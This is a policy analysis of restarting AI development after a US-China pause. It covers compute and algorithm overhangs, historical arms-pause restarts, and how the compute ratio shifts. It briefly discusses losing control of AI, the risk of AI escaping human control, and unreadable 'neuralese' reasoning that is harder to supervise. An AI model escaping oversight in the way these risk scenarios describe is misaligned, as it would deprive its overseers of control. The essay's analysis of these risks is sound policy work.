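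The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. A second hundredfold increase would bring the total speed-up to about 625 times, and the same explosion would take less than a day.

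If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, the exponent in Gan's law is 0.7. With Gan's exponent of 0.5, the hundredfold rise in compute gives only 100^0.5 = 10 times the speed, and a year's progress would take about five weeks. The table applies both exponents to the American compute stock in the slower-growth case described earlier and to Forethought's figures. It assumes that developers use the same share of the stock for research before and after the pause.

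| Situation at the restart | Compute relative to start | Speed-up, exponent 0.5 | Speed-up, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, United States | 2.3 times | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| After two years, United States | 5 times | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| After five years, United States | 24 times | 4.9 | 9 |
| Plan A in 2033 | 100 times | 10 | 25 |
| Plan A in 2040 | 10,000 times | 100 | 625 |

The choice of exponent hardly matters for a pause of one or two years, but after a decade of rapid building, both the exponent and the assumed growth in compute matter a great deal. At 2.5-fold a year, the stock of compute would take about five years to grow 100-fold, rather than three.

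The tenfold speed-up also applies at a fixed level of capability. The whole takeoff period in Gan's model would shrink by less, from 18 months to about 3, because those 18 months already included a lot of growth in compute.

Part of the disagreement between 0.5 and 0.7 may be about who is doing the research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how to separate the two inputs. In an appendix they let the pace of algorithmic progress depend on

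(experiment compute^(1−α) × research labor^α)^λ

Here α is the weight on labor, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. When the researchers are human, extra chips raise only experiment compute, so the exponent on compute is λ × (1−α). When the researchers are AI systems running on the same chips, extra chips raise both labor and experiment compute, so the exponent is λ. If λ were 0.7 and α were 0.3, the exponent would be 0.49 with human researchers and 0.7 with automated ones. On those made-up numbers, Gan's figure would suit a restart with today's research methods, and the AI Futures Project's would suit one in which AI systems did the research.

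A laboratory could test this directly by giving two identical teams of AI agents the same research problem, but one team ten times as much compute, and measuring how long each takes to find an equally good improvement. If the exponent is 0.5, the team with more compute should finish 3.2 times as fast. If it is 0.7, that team should finish 5 times as fast. The test would have to use problems hard enough to resemble frontier research, and vary the compute for experiments separately from the compute that runs the agents, since either could be the bottleneck. Neither estimate comes from such a test, so a negotiator should treat both as possible.

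Faster research after a pause matters most to people who think the world would be fairly safe without one. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up could not make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, then building 100 times as much compute during the pause and losing control of the agreement could do great harm, because the pause would have removed the shortage that kept progress slow.

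### Methods discovered but not used

Knowledge can also build up during a pause. Under Plan A, companies may keep looking for better algorithms if they publish them, and the body that runs the agreement decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought argues that the list of banned methods would grow each year, and a country that broke the agreement could apply all of them almost at once.

The size of this second overhang depends on how quickly methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data on open models that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year. Three years at that rate would cut it about 43-fold, so a training run that needed 10^26 operations before the pause would need about 2.3 × 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish that run in less than a day.

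A real pause would probably leave fewer unused methods than that. Many improvements come from large experiments, which an agreement limiting the size of runs would also restrict. Developers would have to check whether methods tested only on small models still worked on large ones, and some would fail. If the pace of improvement fell to 1.9-fold a year, three years would give about a 7-fold saving. For a country with little chipmaking of its own, that would still be as valuable as several years of new chips at recent rates.

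Unused training methods multiply the effect of unused chips. With 24 times the compute and methods that need a seventh as much, a developer could train with the equivalent of 168 times its old capacity. Methods would be harder to control than chips, because inspectors can count data centers, while a published algorithm is available to everyone, including small projects and countries outside the agreement. Forethought also worries that more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and know-how to start an intelligence explosion of their own.

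A full freeze on chipmaking and construction would stop the hardware overhang from growing, but algorithms would keep improving unless the agreement also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Without such restrictions, a developer would come out of the freeze with roughly the same chips and better ways to use them. Whether that helped one country more than the other would depend largely on whether the research had been public.

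### Steps that more compute cannot shorten

Readers of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected to the 25-fold figure because research needs more than compute. One gave the example of a task where each attempt takes a week to produce a result, so no amount of compute would make the first result arrive sooner. To fit a year's progress into a day, an AI system would have to find a way around nearly every such wait immediately, without any chance to learn from mistakes.

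Another reader argued that training is the bottleneck. Today's models can produce ideas perhaps 100 times as fast as people, but they acquire deep new skills mainly when developers train the next model with reinforcement learning, which takes months. Notes in a model's working memory, for example, do not teach it to play chess well. If research keeps requiring new skills, slow retraining limits its pace.

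Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest speeds up k times, the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a tenth of the work can't be sped up and extra compute makes the rest 25 times as fast, research overall goes about 7 times as fast. Even unlimited compute could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

The seven-month restart sequence described earlier shows the same effect. If a developer had 24 times as much compute and used it only to shorten the three months of pretraining, pretraining would take about four days, but the whole sequence would still take a little over four months. Extra compute would also shorten some of the reinforcement learning, though a developer in a competitive restart would probably use part of the gain to train a larger model instead.

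These objections are stronger against the 625-fold figure than against Gan's tenfold figure, because waits of a day or a week hardly matter to a process that takes two months but dominate one that takes a day. Developers could also remove some waits by preparing clusters, training tasks and safety documents during the pause, and AI systems may get better at predicting the results of experiments without running them. In the same discussion, a reader replied that current models may already be clever enough to design a successor that learns as it works, which would remove the retraining bottleneck.

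### How capability has followed compute so far

The best evidence on the link between compute and capability comes from a period without a pause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes people. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's research compute, including training and experiments, grew steadily at nearly the same rate over those years.

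In one model, compute raises capability directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, by supporting the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The model implies that the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. With the two rates nearly equal, 100 times the research compute would correspond to tasks roughly 100 times as long, once researchers had time to use it.

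One check on part of the model compared differently sized versions of two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the training method is the same and only the compute differs. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model was trained. Such smooth gains suggest that a country that resumed training with more compute could expect a better model without waiting for new ideas.

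The paper does not treat the test as decisive. It covers only two families, the curve flattened at the top before the adjustment, and many of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is another reason not to infer capability from the size of the final run. That disclosure is easier to reconcile with the paper's model, which also counts the compute spent on experiments.

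Their forecast describes nearly the opposite of an overhang, with slower compute growth delaying progress. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute spending grows more slowly after about 2028, they estimated that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. If they are right, a freeze on chips would slow progress considerably even if training stayed legal.

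The model assumes that experiments, rather than the number of researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out the explosive progress that the dry tinder argument depends on, in which AI researchers improve software on a fixed stock of chips. The model is therefore more useful for predicting a restart in the next few years than one after AI has automated research. The relationship between compute and capability could also change after 2025, the last year in the data.

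### Spending the extra compute on safety

A developer could use its overhang for safety research instead of speed. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a lab spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then retraces its old path with an eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. In that scenario, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. The safer policy cuts the risk to 2% under Gan's central assumption about how productive safety research is, and to 8% if the research is only 69% as productive. Users receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so these percentages are illustrations of a trade-off, not predictions.

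Extra compute can also let developers use models that are easier to supervise. Forethought, despite its worries, accepts that making AI more capable through more compute is likely safer than doing so through better software. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, while those with few chips would be tempted to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

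A faster restart may even reduce some risks. Gan calculated the effect of a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff, assuming nobody learned anything about safety during the pause. The chance of catastrophe still fell by almost 5 percentage points, because the lab then spent less time at each dangerous level of capability. This result assumes that the danger of each advance depends on its size and not its speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, the faster restart could raise the risk instead. Even under Gan's assumption, a pause that began after about month 13 of the takeoff raised the risk, because the lab spent the pause operating a model that was already dangerous.

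Each of these safer uses requires the developer to give up speed. After a one-year pause, a lab that followed its old path with an eighth of its compute would move half as fast, at the same level of capability, as an identical rival that used half of its compute. If both governments had agreed on the terms of the restart, they could hold their companies to the slower pace. If the agreement had collapsed, each side would have to expect the other to use its compute for speed.

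Plan A therefore includes a way to eliminate the overhang if the deal fails. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular coded permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would detect cheating within days, be able to destroy the machines before the cheater had copied its models elsewhere, and be willing to do so. The country that struck first would expect to lose its own data centers in return. Because a cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly, the threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, and carrying it out would wreck much of both economies.

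Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. It sees the main drawback as losing the safety advantage of gaining capability through compute. Better algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. But a government could later let companies build more compute, although this would take years, whereas reversing a buildup would mean persuading companies to destroy data centers and factories they had already paid for.

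## How earlier arms pauses ended

Nobody has yet seen a restart of the kind Gan and Forethought describe, but rival powers have paused and later resumed other arms competitions. The United States and the Soviet Union held no nuclear tests between November 1958 and September 1961. Britain, Japan and the United States started no new battleships between 1923 and 1936.

One hypothesis is that the side that chooses when to end a pause and prepares for it leads in the first months, while the side with the larger industry leads later. The nuclear case fits the first part. In the naval case, Japan ended the treaties but was the last of the three powers to put a new battleship into service, and the United States went on to build five times as many as Japan, which fits only the second part.

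### The nuclear test moratorium

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while diplomats negotiated a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the talks but not the suspension, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle, who helped run the American tests, wrote this official history. Neither country tested for the next 34 months, although no treaty required them to stop and no inspectors checked.

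Soviet engineers used the pause to build a test area for explosions of around 100 megatons on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*). On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, their leading physicist, objected, and Khrushchev angrily overruled him (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). American intelligence learned of the decision only when Moscow announced it on 30 August. A week later, an estimate in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) dated the decision to late July, at least two weeks too late if Wellerstein's sources are right. It was right that work on the test sites had been under way for many months.

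The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, two days after the announcement. Ogle counts 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. Russia's official list later raised the autumn total to 59. At Novaya Zemlya alone, 24 atmospheric tests released 86 megatons, about four times as much as all earlier tests there combined. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons by the official figure and 58 by the figure Khalturin and colleagues prefer.

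Sakharov's team designed and built that bomb in about four months. They could work that fast partly because they had a huge casing left over from a project cancelled in the 1950s and a more efficient warhead design that Soviet scientists had tested in February 1958. Much of their speed therefore came from work kept from before the pause.

Khrushchev also had more reason than Kennedy to end the moratorium. The United States had many times as many nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any long-range missiles. The confrontation over Berlin also made Khrushchev want to look tough. Early in August, a scientific panel told Kennedy that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. During the panel's discussions, Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that if American underground tests provoked Soviet tests in the atmosphere, the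 Soviet Union could overtake the United States.

### Why the American tests came later

Kennedy ordered underground testing on 5 September, and the United States set off a small explosion in Nevada ten days later. It could move that fast because scientists there had kept digging for other projects during the moratorium, including research on detecting foreign nuclear tests and on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. By August the site had about 20,000 feet of usable tunnel and four holes 500 feet deep.

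Even so, the laboratories had enough equipment to measure only three or four tests properly. Officials had put off buying instrument cable because the orders might have revealed that they were preparing to test. When permission came, they told the laboratories that keeping to the schedule mattered more than collecting data. Bradbury replied that, in the unanimous opinion of his senior staff, the procedure "appears insane".

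The Pacific sites for larger tests were in much worse shape. The Americans had disbanded the task force that ran them and dismantled most of the equipment. In January 1960 the Defense Department had decided that it was no longer worth staying ready to resume testing there within a year. Kennedy announced on 2 November 1961 that he had ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, and the first Pacific explosion followed on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. Kennedy took two of those months to decide, and the task force took nearly six to prepare.

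Historians and participants disagree about how much of that delay to blame on poor preparation. John Foster, a former weapons laboratory director, stressed the dismantled sites in his foreword to Ogle's book. Ogle also gives considerable weight to Kennedy's reluctance. He dreaded atmospheric testing and allowed only tests that would provide important information the country could not get otherwise. In late September the laboratories had proposed dropping existing bombs from aircraft, with minimal instruments, within weeks. Kennedy did not approve the plan that autumn, so at least part of the delay was a political choice.

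The Pacific series, Operation Dominic, comprised more than 30 explosions with a combined yield of about 40 megatons, less than the single Soviet test of 30 October. One high-altitude test succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in October 1962, after a series of missile failures.

The United States quickly caught up in the number of tests, conducting only 10 in the last months of 1961 but 96 in 1962, when the Soviet Union conducted 79. It did not catch up in yield, because the Soviet Union released another 133 megatons at Novaya Zemlya in 1962 while the American government deliberately kept its explosions small to limit fallout. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests. The treaty ended the competition in large explosions before the United States could show what its larger industry was capable of.

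The Soviet head start did not change the military balance much. According to the September intelligence estimate, weapons developed in these tests could not enter service within the next few months. The United States kept its much larger arsenal throughout. Khrushchev's main gains were what his scientists learned and how alarming he looked during the Berlin crisis.

### Paying to stay ready

After 1961, American leaders considered the ability to resume nuclear testing worth paying for. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, "We have no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing." When the Senate considered the test ban that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on four safeguards, one of which was the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

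For several years the government made serious preparations to resume nuclear testing. The Air Force and the laboratories turned three jets into flying instrument stations, and crews rehearsed in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968, according to Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people. In 1964 the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Nuclear Tests* that officials were considering how to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet breach.

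Funding for the readiness programme fell from 1969, as a return to atmospheric testing came to seem unlikely and money went to other programmes. The programme ended in 1975. Ten years later, Ogle's editors, who had worked on it, reported that the military had lost its knowledge of how to run atmospheric tests.

Readiness for underground tests later declined in the same way. The United States last tested underground in 1992. A 1993 presidential directive required the country to be able to resume testing within two to three years, and in 2003 Congress asked for that time to be cut to 18 months. Steeves (2020) still considered it an open question whether the country was as prepared as the law required.

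Ogle's editors concluded that people and equipment stay ready only if they have closely related and useful work to do in the meantime. The contrast between Nevada and the Pacific is good evidence for this, because the same government faced the same surprise in both places. Carter administration officials reached a similar conclusion in 1978 and decided that any complete test ban should last only a few years and allow very small explosions. An AI agreement that permitted mid-sized training runs would preserve skills in much the same way.

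Small-scale work can also lead to overconfidence. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that his laboratory had certified some weapons during the moratorium without testing them, relying on theory and computer models. After testing resumed, some of them did not work as designed. Thorn was arguing against a new test ban and had reason to stress the failures, but an AI developer could face a similar problem with new methods that had never run on a large model.

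### Battleships after 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battleship tonnage to 60% of the American or British figure. It also capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, banned building them for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the ban to the end of 1936 for Britain, Japan and the United States. Japan's navy resented the 60% ratio, and in December 1934 the Japanese government gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty.

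| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First keel laid after the holiday | 1 January 1937 | 27 October 1937 | 4 November 1937 |
| First new battleship in service | December 1940 | April 1941 | December 1941 |
| New battleships completed by the end of 1944 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Largest guns on these ships | 14-inch | 16-inch | 18.1-inch |

Britain started building two battleships on the first day it legally could because it had prepared in advance. The Admiralty chose 14-inch guns in 1935, before diplomats had finished negotiating a new limit on gun size, because waiting would have delayed the ships. It ordered the guns before the keels were laid. American designers also planned for 14-inch guns but left room for larger ones. When Japan refused to accept a 14-inch limit, President Roosevelt switched to 16-inch guns in July 1937, and the first American keel was laid in October.

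Japan had prepared at least as hard, but for a ship that was much more difficult to build. Its designers began work in 1934 and went through more than twenty designs before settling on the *Yamato* class, at about 64,000 tons. The naval yard at Kure had to deepen a dock for the first one. Japan could not build as many ships as the United States, so its navy wanted ships that the Americans could not easily match. An American ship with comparable guns would probably have been too wide for the Panama Canal.

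Japan hid the size of these ships but not the fact that it was building something large. When Japan refused in 1938 to disclose its plans, Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The United States built its *Iowa* class under the new limit.

Japan prepared best for aircraft carriers, which the treaties also limited. During the treaty years it designed naval support ships that its yards could later convert into carriers, and one of them, the *Zuihō*, entered service as a carrier in December 1940. A year later Japan had ten carriers, while the United States had three in the Pacific and others elsewhere because it had to guard two oceans.

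Industrial capacity then decided the naval race between the United States and Japan. In 1937 the United States made about nine times as much steel as Japan. After Germany defeated France in 1940, Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the navy. Between December 1942 and Japan's surrender, American yards delivered 17 large carriers of the *Essex* class. Japan completed four purpose-built fleet carriers after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and aircraft sank both of its giant battleships.

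The treaties had been better for Japan than open competition. They allowed it 60% of American battleship tonnage when its industry could support perhaps a tenth of American output. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate in Washington in 1921, had understood this, but the officers who later ended the treaties focused on the 60% ratio. War also shaped the result, because without it Congress might have paid for far fewer ships. The hypothesis about industry therefore holds only if the larger economy is willing to spend.

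### The value of choosing the date

Khrushchev gained more than Japan did from choosing when the pause ended, largely because he gave so little warning. American scientists had two days' notice of the Soviet tests. British naval planners had two years' notice that the treaties would lapse, which was long enough to design a ship, order its guns and book a yard, so they could be as ready as the Japanese.

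A long notice period in an AI agreement would similarly reduce the advantage of the side that chose to leave. It would give both countries time to move chips from inference to training and finish their safety reviews, though both could also order more hardware. But a notice clause restrains only a government that leaves lawfully. A government that meant to cheat could prepare for months without announcing it, as Khrushchev did, so the other side would still have to pay to stay ready.

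### Where AI differs

Nuclear test sites have no customers during a test ban, and after 1922 navies stopped ordering the armour and heavy guns that battleships need. Britain's armour industry shrank so far that in 1938 the Admiralty bought thousands of tons of armour from Czechoslovakia. If a pause stopped only training, AI chips would stay in commercial use and the engineers who run them would keep working. The Nevada test site is therefore a better guide than the Pacific sites to how fast a developer could resume, although a pause of years would probably erode skills more than the company halts of 2026 did. A full freeze on chipmaking would be more like the halt in battleship building after 1922.

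Training is also easier to hide than an atmospheric explosion, which scatters radioactive debris around the world. Underground tests were harder to detect. In 1961 Kennedy's scientific panel thought the Soviet Union could have held some in secret, but found no evidence that it had. A training run leaves no debris and sends no shock through the ground, and a small one can finish within weeks. The better-prepared side could therefore use its head start before the other side knew the pause was over.

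The largest difference between battleships and AI models is that a new model can help build the next one. Japan's early advantages in battleships did not speed up its shipyards, so the United States had years to outbuild it. If a new model made its developer's research much faster, a lead of a few months could grow before the country with the larger industry had time to respond. But the country with more chips could run more copies of such a model as researchers as soon as it had one.

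## Whether a restart would reverse or widen the American lead

The American lead in compute would almost certainly survive a pause of two years or less, and probably one of five years. It would be in serious doubt only after a long pause in which China bought American chips on a large scale while American companies ran short of electricity. The lead in models is easier to lose, because a single training run that passes the old frontier needs only a small part of either country's chips.

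One country could therefore have the first new frontier model while the other had more training compute a year after the restart. Over the following years, the country with faster research would usually reach each new level of capability first.

### What each country could switch on

A country's usable compute is the smallest of three amounts: the chips it has, the chips its equipped buildings can hold and the chips its power supply can run. At the end of 2026 the United States has about 36 million H100-equivalents, with power for perhaps 33 million. China has about 2.7 million, the middle of the range estimated earlier, and more than enough electricity to run them all. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is therefore 12 or 13 to 1. If Chinese developers kept the million or so H100-equivalents they rent abroad, and Beijing let in the 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong, the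 ratio would fall to about 8 to 1.

These figures fit Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which describes chips as the limit on China's compute and energy as the main limit on data centers everywhere else. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* finds essentially no spare capacity in the U.S. power sector, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply.

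After five years, a lack of power could leave most American chips idle. In the slower-growth case for American chips, the United States would own about 870 million H100-equivalents. If it added only 21 GW of power for AI each year, as in 2026, and chips became 40% more efficient annually, it could run about 330 million of them. China would have at most about 110 million.

Those Chinese chips would need between 60 and 220 GW of IT power, depending on whether Huawei's chips gain efficiency as fast as Nvidia's. All of China's standard racks had a nominal capacity of 36 GW in March 2026. So if Chinese chipmakers did well enough to narrow the gap, China would have to build several times its present data center capacity in five years. It could probably do so, but spare electricity alone would not be enough.

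China could overtake the United States without buying American chips only if American power additions fell to half the 2026 level, chips stopped becoming more efficient, and Chinese chipmakers reached the top of their range. The United States could then run about 84 million H100-equivalents, compared with China's 110 million. Even then, American companies could put chips abroad. Phillips Robins et al. describe Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract data centers.

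Financing may slow a restart in both countries. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter the five largest American cloud companies would be spending more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. Further growth in spending would then depend on lenders and shareholders, who might hesitate if a pause looked likely to last. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the Chinese buildout depends more on the state and on parent companies with other businesses.

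Each government could also obstruct the other. Rhodium Group warns that China controls critical raw materials, magnets and batteries that American manufacturers need. It also considers China the only country with a credible path to making the whole range of AI technology alone. However, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

### How the ratio changes during a pause

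A simple rule links the compute ratio at the start of a pause to the ratio at the end:

ratio after N years = starting ratio × (US growth / Chinese growth)^N

Growth here means how many times larger each country's total stock of chips becomes in a year, not how fast its yearly purchases grow. If the United States starts with 10 times as much compute as China, and the Chinese stock triples every year while the American stock doubles, the ratio shrinks by a third each year and reaches 1 after about 5.7 years (ln 10 / ln 1.5). If both stocks grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 10 to 1 however long the pause lasts, and if the American stock grows faster, the ratio rises.

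Real growth rates are less favourable to China. The table starts from a ratio of 13 to 1 and uses the average growth implied by the earlier chip forecasts for five years from January 2027.

| Case | US stock, growth a year | Chinese stock, growth a year | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chinese chip output | 1.89 | 1.54 | 37 to 1 |
| High Chinese chip output | 1.89 | 2.10 | 8 to 1 |
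| High Chinese output, US short of power | 1.56 | 2.10 | 3 to 1 |

China would have to multiply its stock by about 3.2 every year to draw level in five years against the slower American case. In the high case, its stock grows by a factor of 2.1 a year. If the United States stayed short of power and both growth rates held, China would draw level after about eight and a half years.

A shorter pause would do little to help China catch up. After two years the ratio would be between 16 and 39 to 1 if American companies could power their new chips, and at least 9 to 1 if they could not. The American stock would grow fast at first because the chips due in 2027 and 2028 come from factories, memory makers and packaging plants that are already expanding.

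During a full freeze, both countries' chip stocks would stay nearly constant, so the ratio would stay near 13 to 1. If 3% of American chips and 9% of Chinese chips failed each year, the ratio would rise to 15 to 1 after two years and 18 to 1 after five. Once the freeze ended, new chips would take at least five months to arrive, so the ratio would change little in the first year.

### Would Plan A even things up?

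Forethought argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States. In the plan, as Gan summarises it, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, halt progress in 2035 once AI matches the best human experts, and lift the halt in 2040. Before the deal, the United States holds 80% of the world's compute, China 8% and other countries 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, so the United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China, down from 10 times. Most of the share the United States loses goes to other countries.

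By the ratio rule, the Chinese stock would have to grow about 19% faster than the American stock every year for ten years to match Forethought's figure. In the high case for Chinese chipmaking, it grows 11% faster on average over the first five years, and the difference then increases because American growth has slowed. If both countries kept their later growth rates, the ratio after ten years would be about 1.3 to 1. In the low case, it would still be about 10 to 1. Forethought's figure is within the range that present trends allow, but reaching it would require Chinese production of memory and logic chips to go nearly as well as it could.

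China gains more slowly in forecasts of a world without Plan A. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of AI compute will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031. An earlier *Compute Forecast* reported the AI Futures Project's assumption that the American share will fall from 87% in 2026 to 84% by the end of the decade while China's rises from 11% to almost 16%. Under that assumption, China's stock again grows about 11% faster each year than America's. The 11% share is measured in gigawatts, which overstates China's computing capacity because Huawei's chips need two to three times as much power for the same arithmetic.

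Forethought's second worry is that China would also catch up in methods, because Plan A makes all algorithms public. If the deal collapsed in 2040, China would enter a race with four-sevenths of American compute, the same knowledge and a larger manufacturing industry. Forethought thinks it very plausible that China would end up dominant, but it judges that Plan A reduces the risk of AI escaping human control by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

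If each side carried out its threat to destroy the other's data centers, China would lose most of its gains in compute. Both would have to rely on stored chips, which are split in the same proportions as before the deal, so the ratio would return to 10 to 1. China would therefore have little reason to punish an American violation this way, since it would end up further behind.

### If the pause includes chip sales

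Selling American chips to China would change the compute ratio between the two countries faster than Chinese chip production could. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this point central to its argument, using projections by the think tank IFP. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, or 10 times as much with it. Selling China one of Nvidia's better chips would cut the advantage to about 2 to 1, and in one of IFP's scenarios, aggressive exports give China more compute than the United States.

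The outcome for 2026 was closer to IFP's projections without large exports. The United States added about 22 million H100-equivalents and China added between 0.4 and 1.5 million, so the American addition was 15 to 55 times as large. The United States had approved sales of the H200, but China took few.

If a pause loosened the chip trade, the United States would again have to decide how many chips to sell to China. One benchmark is China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which has fallen from more than 20% to around 5%, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If China received a fifth of the chips that would otherwise go to American data centers, the United States would have about four times as much compute as China after two years, and between 2.5 and 3.7 times as much after five. To reach parity, China would need about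 60% of the supply over two years, or about half over five.

The result is worse for the United States if it is short of electricity, because chips it could not run at home would run in China. With only 21 GW of new American power a year, the ratio after five years of chip sales could be as low as 1.2 to 1. Companies would also see little loss in selling chips they could not use, so negotiators would probably face pressure to raise the quota during such a shortage.

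Beijing might not accept the chips. The Fudan article describes Chinese worries that the chips could be tampered with in the United States, where American rules require each one to be tested. It concludes that China is unlikely to accept conditional approval in place of fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on supplies it considers insecure. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing means this. A treaty with guaranteed deliveries might change Beijing's mind, but China would still have reason to keep part of its market for Huawei.

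### The first model and the ones after it

The ratio of American to Chinese compute is a poor guide to which country would first pass the old frontier. A developer needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents for a month to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and China's largest sites are roughly that size. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next model will take 15 times as many operations. But if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.9 each year, an equivalent model would take only about 4 × 10^26 operations after a two-year pause. VNET's site in Inner Mongolia, at the size planned for late 2027, could complete that run in a month.

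A developer that had prepared during the pause might need two months to produce a new model, while an unprepared one might need seven. That five-month difference is about as large as the present American lead.

A treaty ceiling at today's frontier would also let Chinese developers catch up lawfully. In Gan's model, a follower with 7% of the leader's compute needs nine months to catch up. The American lead would therefore be nearly gone after a six-month pause, and after a two-year pause both countries would probably restart from the same level. With a ceiling of 10^24 operations, the gap would remain, and an American company would very likely have the first new model.

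A five-month head start would matter little against a much larger stock of chips. Suppose both countries start from the same level, China starts five months early, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. With 13 times as much compute, the United States would move about 3.6 times as fast and catch up 5 / (3.6 − 1), or about two, months after it started. With 3 times as much it would need about seven months, and with 1.2 times as much, more than four years. Catching up would take longer if the work includes waits that more chips cannot shorten. These estimates also ignore the possibility that the first new model makes its developer's own research much faster, although China would not gain much of that speedup from five months of slow research.

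In Gan's model, the secret follower described earlier starts training on the first day of a 36-month pause, while the leader keeps its promise until the end. The follower passes the frozen frontier in month 12, but the leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches the end of the takeoff first, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research runs at only 0.131 of the leader's pace at the same capability.

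The finishing month follows from the model's equations:

finishing month = 12 × log₂(2^(c/12) + 1.83/r)

The variable c is the month a country starts advancing from the frozen frontier, and r is its research speed relative to the leader's. For the leader, c is 36 and r is 1, which gives month 39.6. For Gan's follower, c is 12 and r is 0.131, which gives month 48, more than eight months too late to match the leader.

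However, Gan's follower has only about 2% of the leader's compute, while China has 6% to 8%. With 7%, c is about 9 and r about 0.27, so the follower would finish first, in month 37. The follower wins if it has more than about 5% of the leader's compute. The United States could still finish first if it noticed the violation and restarted by about month 32, nearly two years after the follower had passed it.

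For that to happen, China would need to hide most of its chips. Five percent of the American stock is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of what China has. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that under the plan, the American government could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. The other 1.5% would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents today. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in ten weeks, which would be enough for a first new model, but they would be far too few to win the race that followed.

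Inspectors would therefore also have to guard against small hidden clusters, because one could spoil an agreement by producing a single forbidden model. The number of chips that could be hidden grows with the total stock. After five years in the high case, 1.5% of China's chips would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 holds now.

A large compute advantage also gives the United States room for a careful restart. In Gan's model, a follower cannot overtake a leader whose own research is at least as fast as the follower's whenever the two are level. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could stay ahead by putting in about 4% of its own at today's compute ratio, 17% at 3 to 1, or about 42% at 1.2 to 1. American governments could therefore impose strict safety rules after a short pause without losing the lead, but chip sales to China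 would remove much of that margin.

### How many months ahead

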